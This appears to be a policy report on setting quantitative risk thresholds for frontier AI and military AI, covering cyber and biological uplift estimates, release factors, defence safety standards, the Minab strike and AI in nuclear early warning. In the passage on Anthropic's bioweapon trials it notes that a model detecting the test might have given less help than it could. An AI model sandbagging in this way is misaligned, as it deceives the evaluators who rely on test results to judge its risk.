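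The laws set no maximum likelihood for either figure, so they supply only the severity part of a risk threshold. A model with a one in ten chance of contributing to 51 deaths and one with a one in a billion chance both involve harm of the stated size. SB 53 also penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a company could comply more easily with a lax framework than with a strict one. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices match the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

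Most companies have not supplied the missing likelihood themselves. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, which was among the most serious gaps.

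### From a cyber capability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to express the companies' thresholds in a common unit. For cyberattacks, they start with the expected harm from each kind of attack, which is the number of attempts a year (N), multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), multiplied by the harm from each success (h). They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the differences:

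added harm = sum over kinds of attack of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They then multiply the result by a factor, s, that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet and 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy a downloaded model and remove its safeguards.

The baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion a year.

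They estimate the effect of AI using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. They assume that public access to it would lead to 5,000 more ransomware attempts of this kind, a 10% increase, and that 60% of these would succeed. The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

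Grouped by the attackers' skill, the ten kinds of attack give these totals:

| Attacks | Harm a year without AI | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
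| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

The way a company releases the model then changes the result enormously:

| Who can use the model | Release factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
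| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users is highest for the most skilled attackers, because a hostile state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion of added harm a year as their reference. To stay below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access would allow. An auditor can therefore test a company's claim that it "vets its users" by measuring how many attackers get through.

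The $1 billion threshold comes from SB 53, but the comparison is loose because the law applies to a single incident. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small frauds, none of which would reach the threshold individually.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm would total $500 billion, and they guessed the release factors. They make a strong claim only about public access, for which added harm exceeds $1 billion even if the baseline is $100 billion. The added harm from vetted access falls below the reference in their calculation, but it would exceed the reference if attackers slipped through at a slightly higher rate. At 2% of public exposure, it would be $1.36 billion.

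A more serious problem is that the capability test hardly affects the total. Only the $18 billion for attacks on large companies depends on how often the model completes the simulated attack. A model that failed every trial would still add $49.9 billion a year in the calculation, nearly 50 times the reference. The calculation therefore can't establish where the threshold belongs between weak and strong models.

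The 60% success rate is also uncertain. In the same paper, multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4%. At that rate, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion. The difference matters if defenders also use AI, which the main calculation leaves out. Anterola and colleagues answer that $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders completely cancelled the added harm from the two least skilled groups. At the lower success rate, only about $2.8 billion would remain. Using the lowest baseline as well would reduce this to about $0.55 billion, which is under the reference.

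Other simplifications lower the estimate. The $67.9 billion counts only additional attacks and assumes that AI doesn't help existing attackers succeed more often. If attackers in the first three groups achieved the same success rates in all their attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion. AI may also increase the number of attacks by much more than the 2% to 20% in the calculation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

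Anterola and colleagues base their proposed limit on whether a model can complete the entire simulated attack, not on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards for any model that can do so with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The budget has to be fixed because models get further when they can process more text. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 trials, and the company rated it High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross, whereas a shared limit would have applied to both models.

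The proposal requires the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. That doesn't work, because a single success is enough to raise the bound above zero. Failing to detect a real capability is more dangerous than being misled by a lucky run. By the 95% standard used for the vehicle tool, a model that failed all ten trials could still have a completion rate of 26%, so ten trials are far too few to clear a model that millions of people will use.

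Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so the paper bases its limit for this danger on the speed of progress. A model would cross the limit if progress ran at five times its earlier rate for at least three months. This adds as much progress as doubling the rate for a year, which was how Anthropic framed its threshold at the time. On an index of test scores, Anthropic's models improved by about 44 points a year up to Mythos Preview, compared with 16 points a year earlier. This is 2.7 times the earlier rate, well below the fivefold increase needed to cross the limit.

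### Why there is no limit for biological weapons

The same formula gives no usable answer for biological weapons. Police reports and surveys show roughly how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how much harm they typically do. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no records to check their estimates against.

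Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the stages' probabilities of success. AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information, while those that depend on materials, equipment and hands-on skill remain difficult. If planning succeeds half the time and the remaining stages together succeed once in 1,000 attempts, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds overall. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this to one in 1,000, the most that better planning alone could achieve.

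Evidence on how much models help overall is thin and mixed. A 2024 RAND experiment found no significant difference between attack plans made with language models and those made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model that detected the test might have given less help than it could. Meanwhile, laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening the physical barriers.

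A defensible limit would need a test that covers the whole chain, that other groups have validated, and that the best models have not already mastered. Anterola and colleagues found no test that met all three conditions. They could only sketch a future limit, which a model would cross if experts judged that it raised the chance of a successful attack by some factor, such as two, mainly by helping with the physical and hands-on stages. The requirement that the help come mainly at those stages is hard to justify. In the example above, help with planning alone doubled the chance of success, and a successful attack would do the same harm whichever stage the model helped with.

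### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

The harmonisation paper's calculation treats each kind of attack separately, but in practice they are linked. For example, a password stolen by phishing may be the first step in a ransomware attack. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed handling such links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of connected variables. The probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

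A small network might have three variables: whether a model greatly helps phishers, whether it passes a test of writing convincing messages, and whether a given ministry suffers a serious breach within a year. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, experts think before the test that there is a 30% chance the model greatly helps phishers. The yearly chance of a breach is 10% if it does and 2% if it does not, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

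Suppose models that greatly help pass the test 80% of the time and other models pass it 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it greatly helps becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The chance of a breach rises to about 7%. If the threshold is 5% a year, the ministry would have accepted the model before the test but should now add safeguards. The test score matters only as far as it changes the estimate of risk, so it has no fixed pass mark. Evidence from real attacks or from better email filters could change the estimate again.

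Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, and they criticise existing ones for relying on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. Even the few company thresholds with numbers tend to describe abilities. Magic, an AI coding company, set one at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks would follow. In their case study of phishing, Jackson and colleagues split the effect of AI into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and also consider AI defences.

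The white paper does not propose a particular limit. A network's estimates are only as accurate as the probabilities entered into it. If unhelpful models passed the test in the example 60% of the time instead of 20%, the chance of a breach after a pass would be 4.9%, and the ministry would accept the model. The network does make it easy for critics to point to the number they dispute.

### US release decisions without a public threshold

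The US government has begun to influence who can use new models, and when. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

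Early access, limited release and withdrawal work as release decisions because they change who can use a model without changing its abilities. In the harmonisation paper's terms, they lower the release factor. Early access lets officials test a model while few people can use it, a limited release resembles vetted access, and a withdrawal ends public access.

The government has not made public what would trigger each step. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Officials may have good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they could still publish the level of risk they will tolerate. Until they do, a company can't know in advance whether it will have to withdraw a model, and outsiders can't judge whether keeping two models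 off the market for nearly three weeks was too cautious or not cautious enough.

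## Turning the threshold into a deployment decision

Once an army has a risk limit and a risk estimate, a named official has to decide whether the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is low enough to deploy the system.

### Who may accept a risk

Under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, an official must accept every known risk before the system exposes anyone or anything to it. The Pentagon's 5000-series instructions on acquisition determine which official. The long-standing rule is:

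| Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a service such as the Army |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager, who runs one programme |

A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, according to the passage of the standard reproduced on AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition. The department last changed its main acquisition instruction in April 2026 (DAU, *Policies and Guides Change Log*), so a programme should confirm these roles in the current text.

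Local rules can differ. At the test complex covered by the US Air Force supplement of May 2026, the commander accepts High risks without consulting anyone outside the complex, and higher safety offices learn of it within five working days. This is quick and may suit a site where most of the people at risk work for the commander, but it would be much less suitable for a weapon used among civilians, because nobody outside could object until the commander had already accepted the risk.

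The vehicle tool's illustrative upper bound of 0.365 mistaken strikes a year rates as High on the military matrix, so the acquisition executive would decide whether to approve it. The executive could still say yes, because the rule doesn't prohibit any level of risk. The process includes a user representative for the soldiers who want the tool, but no one to represent the passengers on the bus. An army that wants a real limit must therefore add a level of risk that no official may accept.

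### Software control categories and level of rigour

The standard treats software differently from hardware because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine and can't be estimated from past data. Assessors instead ask how much control the software has over something dangerous. The more control it has, and the worse the possible harm, the more assurance work the developers must do. Engineers call the required amount of work the level of rigour. The table paraphrases the standard's five categories and gives the level for each when the software could contribute to a catastrophic accident. Level 1 is the most demanding.

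| Control category | What the software does | Level of rigour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | 1 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 |
| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
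| 4, influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but they need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety-related information | None |

At level 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At level 2 they don't analyse the code, and at level 3 they don't analyse the detailed design either. If a programme leaves level 1 work unfinished, assessors record the software's contribution to risk as High, so a programme can't get a better rating by not looking for faults. The manager must then either pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept a High risk.

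The vehicle tool informs a critical decision, so it could go in category 3, but only if there are several independent safeguards between a flag and a strike. If the army let the tool send coordinates straight to an artillery battery that fired at once, the tool would move to category 1. The category could also change without any change to the software. If an offensive leaves an analyst 72 seconds for each flag, the analyst may approve almost everything, which would give the tool far more control than its design documents describe. Assessors should base the category on the time and information that people have in practice.

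The Air Force supplement limits how far a programme can lower its risk rating by relying on human checks. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If a programme relies on people as a major safeguard, it may not rate the probability of an accident below level C, which the military standard calls "occasional". Signs, training and protective equipment cannot count as a major safeguard on their own. The supplement also says assessors may not omit a hazard because they can't quantify it, which is a useful rule for systems whose failures are hard to predict.

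### Adapting the rules to machine learning

The listed tasks are poorly suited to a neural network. The developers could complete all the required code analysis and still not know why the vehicle tool mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because the error comes from millions of numbers that the network learned from images.

Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command is trying to close this gap. The office has begun to update its software safety regulation so that its criteria for severity, control authority and level of rigour, and its handling of defects, take account of AI. It wants requirements that cover a model's whole life, such as training data that includes dangerous situations, tests that are independent of the training, and constraints on pruning,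 which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. For the vehicle tool, this would mean including buses in snow and haze in the training images, and checking that pruning had not removed the tool's ability to recognise a rare type of bus.

The office sorts AI by how much it does without people, from assistance through teaming to advanced automation. It expects requests to field systems up to the point where AI makes decisions that a person can override, but not for the last step, where nobody can override them.

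Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that can find hazards even when no component has failed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe in context, and finally they work out what could cause each one. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the vehicle tool might look like this:

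- **Someone fails to act:** an analyst does not reject a flag on a bus.
- **Someone acts when they should not:** an officer orders a strike on the bus.
- **The timing or order is wrong:** the analyst withdraws the flag after the aircraft has fired.
- **The action lasts too long or stops too soon:** a hold on firing expires before the second check is finished.

When the office applied the method to a future army aircraft programme, it found missing interfaces between parts of the system and produced new test cases. Mutuel presents the method as a partial solution. The method doesn't estimate probabilities, so the army could use it to decide where to put another safeguard, but not to check whether the tool meets a limit of 0.001 strikes a year.

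A full revision of the standard, MIL-STD-882F, is meant to cover both AI and civilian harm. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the September 2023 update of the existing edition, MIL-STD-882E, as the most current, and the Air Force was still applying that edition in May 2026. Programmes must already assess hazards from AI and autonomy under MIL-STD-882E, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, but while the revision is delayed they have to work out for themselves what level 1 work on a neural network should involve.

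### Refuse, restrict, monitor or deploy

An official can refuse a system, restrict its use, deploy it with monitoring, or deploy it with no special conditions. Officials often combine restrictions with monitoring. The table applies the British-based limit of 0.001 strikes a year to three versions of the vehicle tool.

| Version | Upper bound on strikes a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
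| Tool and analysts as tested | 0.365 | 365 times too high |
| With an independent second check that misses 1 error in 100 | 0.00365 | 3.65 times too high |
| With the second check, and only a fifth of the flags | 0.00073 | Below the limit |

The official should refuse the first two versions and could approve the third, which would use 40 flags a day. Deploying a system without special conditions would make sense only for something like the software that schedules truck repairs.

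Which flags the army keeps matters as much as how many it keeps. The bound would be easier to defend if the army used the tool only on clear days and over terrain like that in the tests. If it saved the tool for hazy days because analysts needed the most help then, it would keep the flags most likely to be wrong. Analysts would have to search for the remaining vehicles by hand, and the comparison should include their mistakes.

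The army also needs evidence that the second check works. By the rule of three, catching 300 errors without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 100. These must be errors the first analyst missed, because those are the only ones the second check has to stop. If the first analyst misses 5% of wrong flags, the army would have to plant about 6,000 to get 300 such errors.

A senior official would still have to sign off on a risk that meets the limit. At 0.00073 a year, the strike falls in the matrix's "remote" band and its risk rates as Serious, so the program executive officer would have to accept the risk and the users would have to agree. Under the Air Force complex's rule on human checks, the probability could not be rated below "occasional", and the risk would remain High on the military matrix.

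### When the checks are not independent

The calculation for the restricted tool multiplies by 1 in 100, which assumes that the second analyst's errors are independent of the first's. If both work from the same hazy image and the second misses half of the errors that got past the first, the bound rises from 0.00073 to 0.0365 strikes a year, more than 36 times the limit.

Even a small overlap is enough to break the limit. Let c be the share of the first analyst's missed errors that have a cause which always defeats the second check too. The second check then misses

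c + (1 − c) × 0.01

of the errors that reach it. If c is 10%, the check misses about 11% of them, and the bound is 0.008 strikes a year, eight times the limit. To stay within the limit, c must be no more than about 0.4%, or 1 error in 270. The army would find it very hard to demonstrate so little overlap between two people looking at the same picture.

A different source of information, such as a radar image, a new photograph from another angle or a report from someone on the ground, would help more than another analyst. The second analyst should also reach a verdict before seeing the first one's, since knowing that a colleague has approved a target may make people look less carefully. Better still, the army could switch the tool off in haze, which would remove the shared cause of error.

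### Monitoring and withdrawal

One strike in 1,370 years is too rare to monitor by counting strikes, so the army has to track something more common that would reveal a problem early, such as wrong flags. At the upper bound of one wrong flag in 1,000, the restricted tool would raise about 1.2 wrong flags in 30 days. The chance of five or more would be under 1%, so the army could decide in advance to suspend the tool if analysts found five within 30 days. If the first snow made one flag in ten wrong, the tool would raise four wrong flags a day, and the army would probably suspend it within two days.

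This alarm depends on analysts noticing the errors, and in haze they may miss half. The army should therefore compare a random sample of flags, including those that analysts approved, with better information gathered later. It should also keep planting errors to check whether analysts are still as alert as they were in the trial.

Some changes should trigger a new assessment even if nothing has gone wrong, including a new region, a new model version, fewer analysts or a sign that the enemy has learned to fool the tool. The Air Force complex reviews High risks every year, Serious ones every two years and the rest every three, and reassesses all of them whenever someone modifies the system. Reassessing after every modification conflicts with rapid updating. If the army installed a new model every month, it would need 12 new acceptances a year, and a live trial of 3,000 flags at 200 a day would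 take 15 days, or half of each version's time in service.

A proposal for the Pentagon would require people to report similar warning signs. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says reportable incidents would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved guardrails or performing materially worse. Events that could foreseeably cause harm would also count, so if a system flagged a bus as a target, the army would have to report it even if someone cancelled the strike.

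An army must also be able to manage without the system. If it has reassigned its analysts because the system made them seem unnecessary, a commander may keep a faulty system running for lack of an alternative. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set US policy in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on secret changes helps monitoring. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could only warn the government, which would have to switch the system off itself.

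### What US and UK policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to FAS, the 2012 version listed human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. The 2023 version requires weapons to have shown appropriate performance under realistic conditions (extract in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), but it sets no maximum probability for an unintended attack.

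Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision of the directive added a one-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions to guide them, but no major new limits. Outsiders can't see how strictly officials apply the process. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

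All weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The US government has said the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The article adds that AI now automates or advises on steps before anyone fires a weapon, which challenges a policy built around the weapon itself. The vehicle tool, for example, would probably escape the senior review because it neither selects a target for attack nor fires, even though a wrong flag could start the sequence that destroys a bus.

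NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. In June, a week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect soldiers and allies if a rapid update shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

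The same memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, National Security Memorandum 25, "and associated guidance". That appears to include the accompanying framework, which prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps to protect rights, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect those rights. The memorandum did order a new governance policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. Those methods could make risk estimates easier to compare, but officials would still need a risk limit to decide which estimates are too high.

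Congress may add firmer rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. Autonomous systems would have to let people intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The department would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help the army replace guesses in its calculation with measured rates. But the bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

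The UK Ministry of Defence set out its approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to the vehicle tool as well as to weapons. The ministry's organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how those organisations develop and use AI. Like the American directive, the policy relies on principles, assessments and named officials, and leaves the tolerable probability of harm to be settled case by case.

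### Waivers and urgent operations

War creates pressure to skip review steps. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch has urged the department to limit its use of waivers. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* contains a legislative provision that would make notification of these waivers a requirement under US law.

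Urgency can justify accepting more risk because the benefit of acting is larger, but it does not make the system more reliable. A waiver should therefore raise the risk limit temporarily without changing the risk estimate, and the official who signs it should still see that estimate.

A short waiver may fit within the yearly limit. Suppose the army expects an attack and wants to use all 200 flags a day for 30 days, with the second check in place. The bound for those 30 days is 0.0003 strikes. The other 335 days, at a fifth of the flags, add 0.00067, which brings the year's total to 0.00097, just under the limit of 0.001. A second 30-day waiver would raise the total to 0.0012 and break the limit. A single waiver would also break it if the attack doubled the number of flags, even if the analysts managed to stay as accurate. The conditions that prompt a waiver are therefore likely to make its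 risk estimate too low.

An expiry date stops a temporary exception from becoming normal practice. Under NSPM-11, agencies must normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. An exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The memorandum has no comparable rule for skipped safety tests, where one would be at least as useful.

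### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

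The causes of the school strike are in dispute. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarised these findings but mentioned only AI as a cause in its headline. Bloomberg also reported that Palantir's Maven system had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account because a person can approve a bad recommendation.

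The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike. Any judgement about what a threshold would have changed therefore depends on which account proves correct.

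If staff cuts weakened the checks, a reassessment rule could have helped. An approval that required a minimum number of trained reviewers would have lapsed when staffing fell below it, forcing an official to accept the higher risk or slow down the targeting. If old imagery was the problem, assessors should have graded their background knowledge as weak. Requiring a recent image of every fixed target could have held back the strike until someone looked again, provided the new image showed signs of a school.

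Maven reportedly helped to produce about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Suppose reviewers wrongly approved only one protected site, such as a school or hospital, in every 1,000 targets. Striking 1,000 approved targets would then carry a 63% chance of hitting at least one such site. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. A planner who did this calculation before the war began would have seen that an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent for a single target, was far too high for a campaign of this size. In September, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

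Testing the software alone might have missed the problem. If the records wrongly described the school as a military site, a program could have processed them as its developers intended and still recommended the school as a target. Human analysts using the same records without AI might have made the same mistake, although they would have had a better chance of noticing it with more time per target.

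The strike also doesn't show how often the process fails. Even if it was the only such mistake among 1,000 targets, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. To narrow that range, the military would have to investigate the other targets, including those where nobody reported civilian deaths.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could compare far more records and images than an analyst can. But if it relies on the same outdated records as the targeting system, it may repeat the error and approve a strike on another school.

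## Worked case: AI in nuclear early warning

A nuclear early-warning system uses satellites and radars to detect missile launches, so that leaders know whether their country is under attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take less, which leaves little time to find a mistake. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposed a risk threshold for states that add AI to early warning or any other part of nuclear command and control. As an example, it suggested keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch under 1 in 10 million a year.

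The risk limit has to cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false warning. This is the accident that AI in early warning is most likely to cause, and a ministry that counted only malfunctions would miss it, because every machine and officer after the warning might perform correctly.

### A limit borrowed from reactor safety

Saltini and Pan take US regulation of nuclear power as their model. Regulators first told the builders of power stations which safety features to install, without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study estimated these likelihoods with event trees and fault trees, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded this work after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark for the results, under which accidents at a reactor should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once per million years of operation.

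A rule like this leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan want to treat nuclear command the same way, whether it runs on floppy disks or the latest AI. States will probably use AI in different ways, and it may fail in new ways faster than anyone can write rules against them.

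Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human control give a false sense of security because they don't limit how often the whole system may fail. Operators can accept a wrong warning without scrutiny, or hesitate over a correct one because they distrust the machine.

### Following one false warning to a launch

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree that begins when an AI hallucinates evidence of an attack, but they don't put numbers in it. The figures here are illustrative.

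| Step | Likelihood | How often a false warning gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reports an attack that is not happening | 2 a year | Twice a year |
| The backup systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 100 | Once in 50 years |
| The operators fail to spot the error | 1 in 100 | Once in 5,000 years |
| The leaders order a launch | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 5 million years |

The result is 2 in 10 million a year, twice the limit. Halving the number of false reports or making any one of the safeguards twice as good would only bring the risk down to the limit, and only if nothing else could lead to an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan apply the limit to all initiating events together, so if hacked sensors and two other faults were each as dangerous as the hallucination, the state would have to keep each of the four below 1 in 40 million a year.

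They also separate technological risk, which comes from the model's unreliability, from integration risk, which depends on where and how people use it. A better model would mainly reduce false reports. How often the operators and leaders fail depends much more on integration.

### When the operators rely on the same AI

The calculation treats the operators' check as independent of the AI. Suppose the operators used to compare each warning with raw satellite and radar data, but now read a summary that the same AI writes. When the backup systems miss an error, the operators now miss it half the time. The risk becomes

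2 × 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year

This is 100 times the limit, although the system has the same safeguards as before and just as many people in the loop.

Part of the cause could be common-cause failure. If the AI invents a missile in both the warning and the summary, even a sceptical operator will find that the two agree. The operators could also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and might accept the AI's account even with the correct radar data in front of them. The state needs to know which problem it has. A separate data feed would remove the common cause, but it wouldn't help operators who never look at it. Training in scepticism would do little if operators have no other data to check.

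Participants in a 2025 workshop noted that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, 2025). The retired US general Jack Shanahan warns that the danger is greatest in a crisis, when people are under stress and short of time (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister estimated that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead (cited in Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). That is too little time for anyone to check raw radar data thoroughly.

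Leaders are also more likely to believe a warning during a crisis. Suppose they would act on 1 in 1,000 false warnings in normal times but 1 in 10 during a crisis, and that crises take up 2% of the time, or about a week a year. If operators rely on the AI, the total risk would rise to about 3 in 100,000 a year. Two-thirds of that risk would come from the week of crisis, so tests in calm conditions would miss most of it.

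### What promises of human control cover

Four of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have made political statements in favour of human control. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain joined it in a similar statement that year. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only the decision to use the weapons. Russia has not made such a statement, although Su and colleagues cite Western studies that find broad support for human control among Russian experts. Pakistan, which is outside the treaty, endorsed the principle at a summit in 2024.

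The word "informing" matters because early warning informs a decision without making it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) imagines a fully automated chain from satellite data to a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human would technically still be in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. In the illustrative event tree, removing the operators would raise the risk to 1 in 50,000 a year, 200 times the limit, even if the leader remained just as sceptical.

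The American defence act for 2025 has the same gap. It says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That principle would stop a computer from launching missiles by itself, but it would not stop one from giving the president misleading information.

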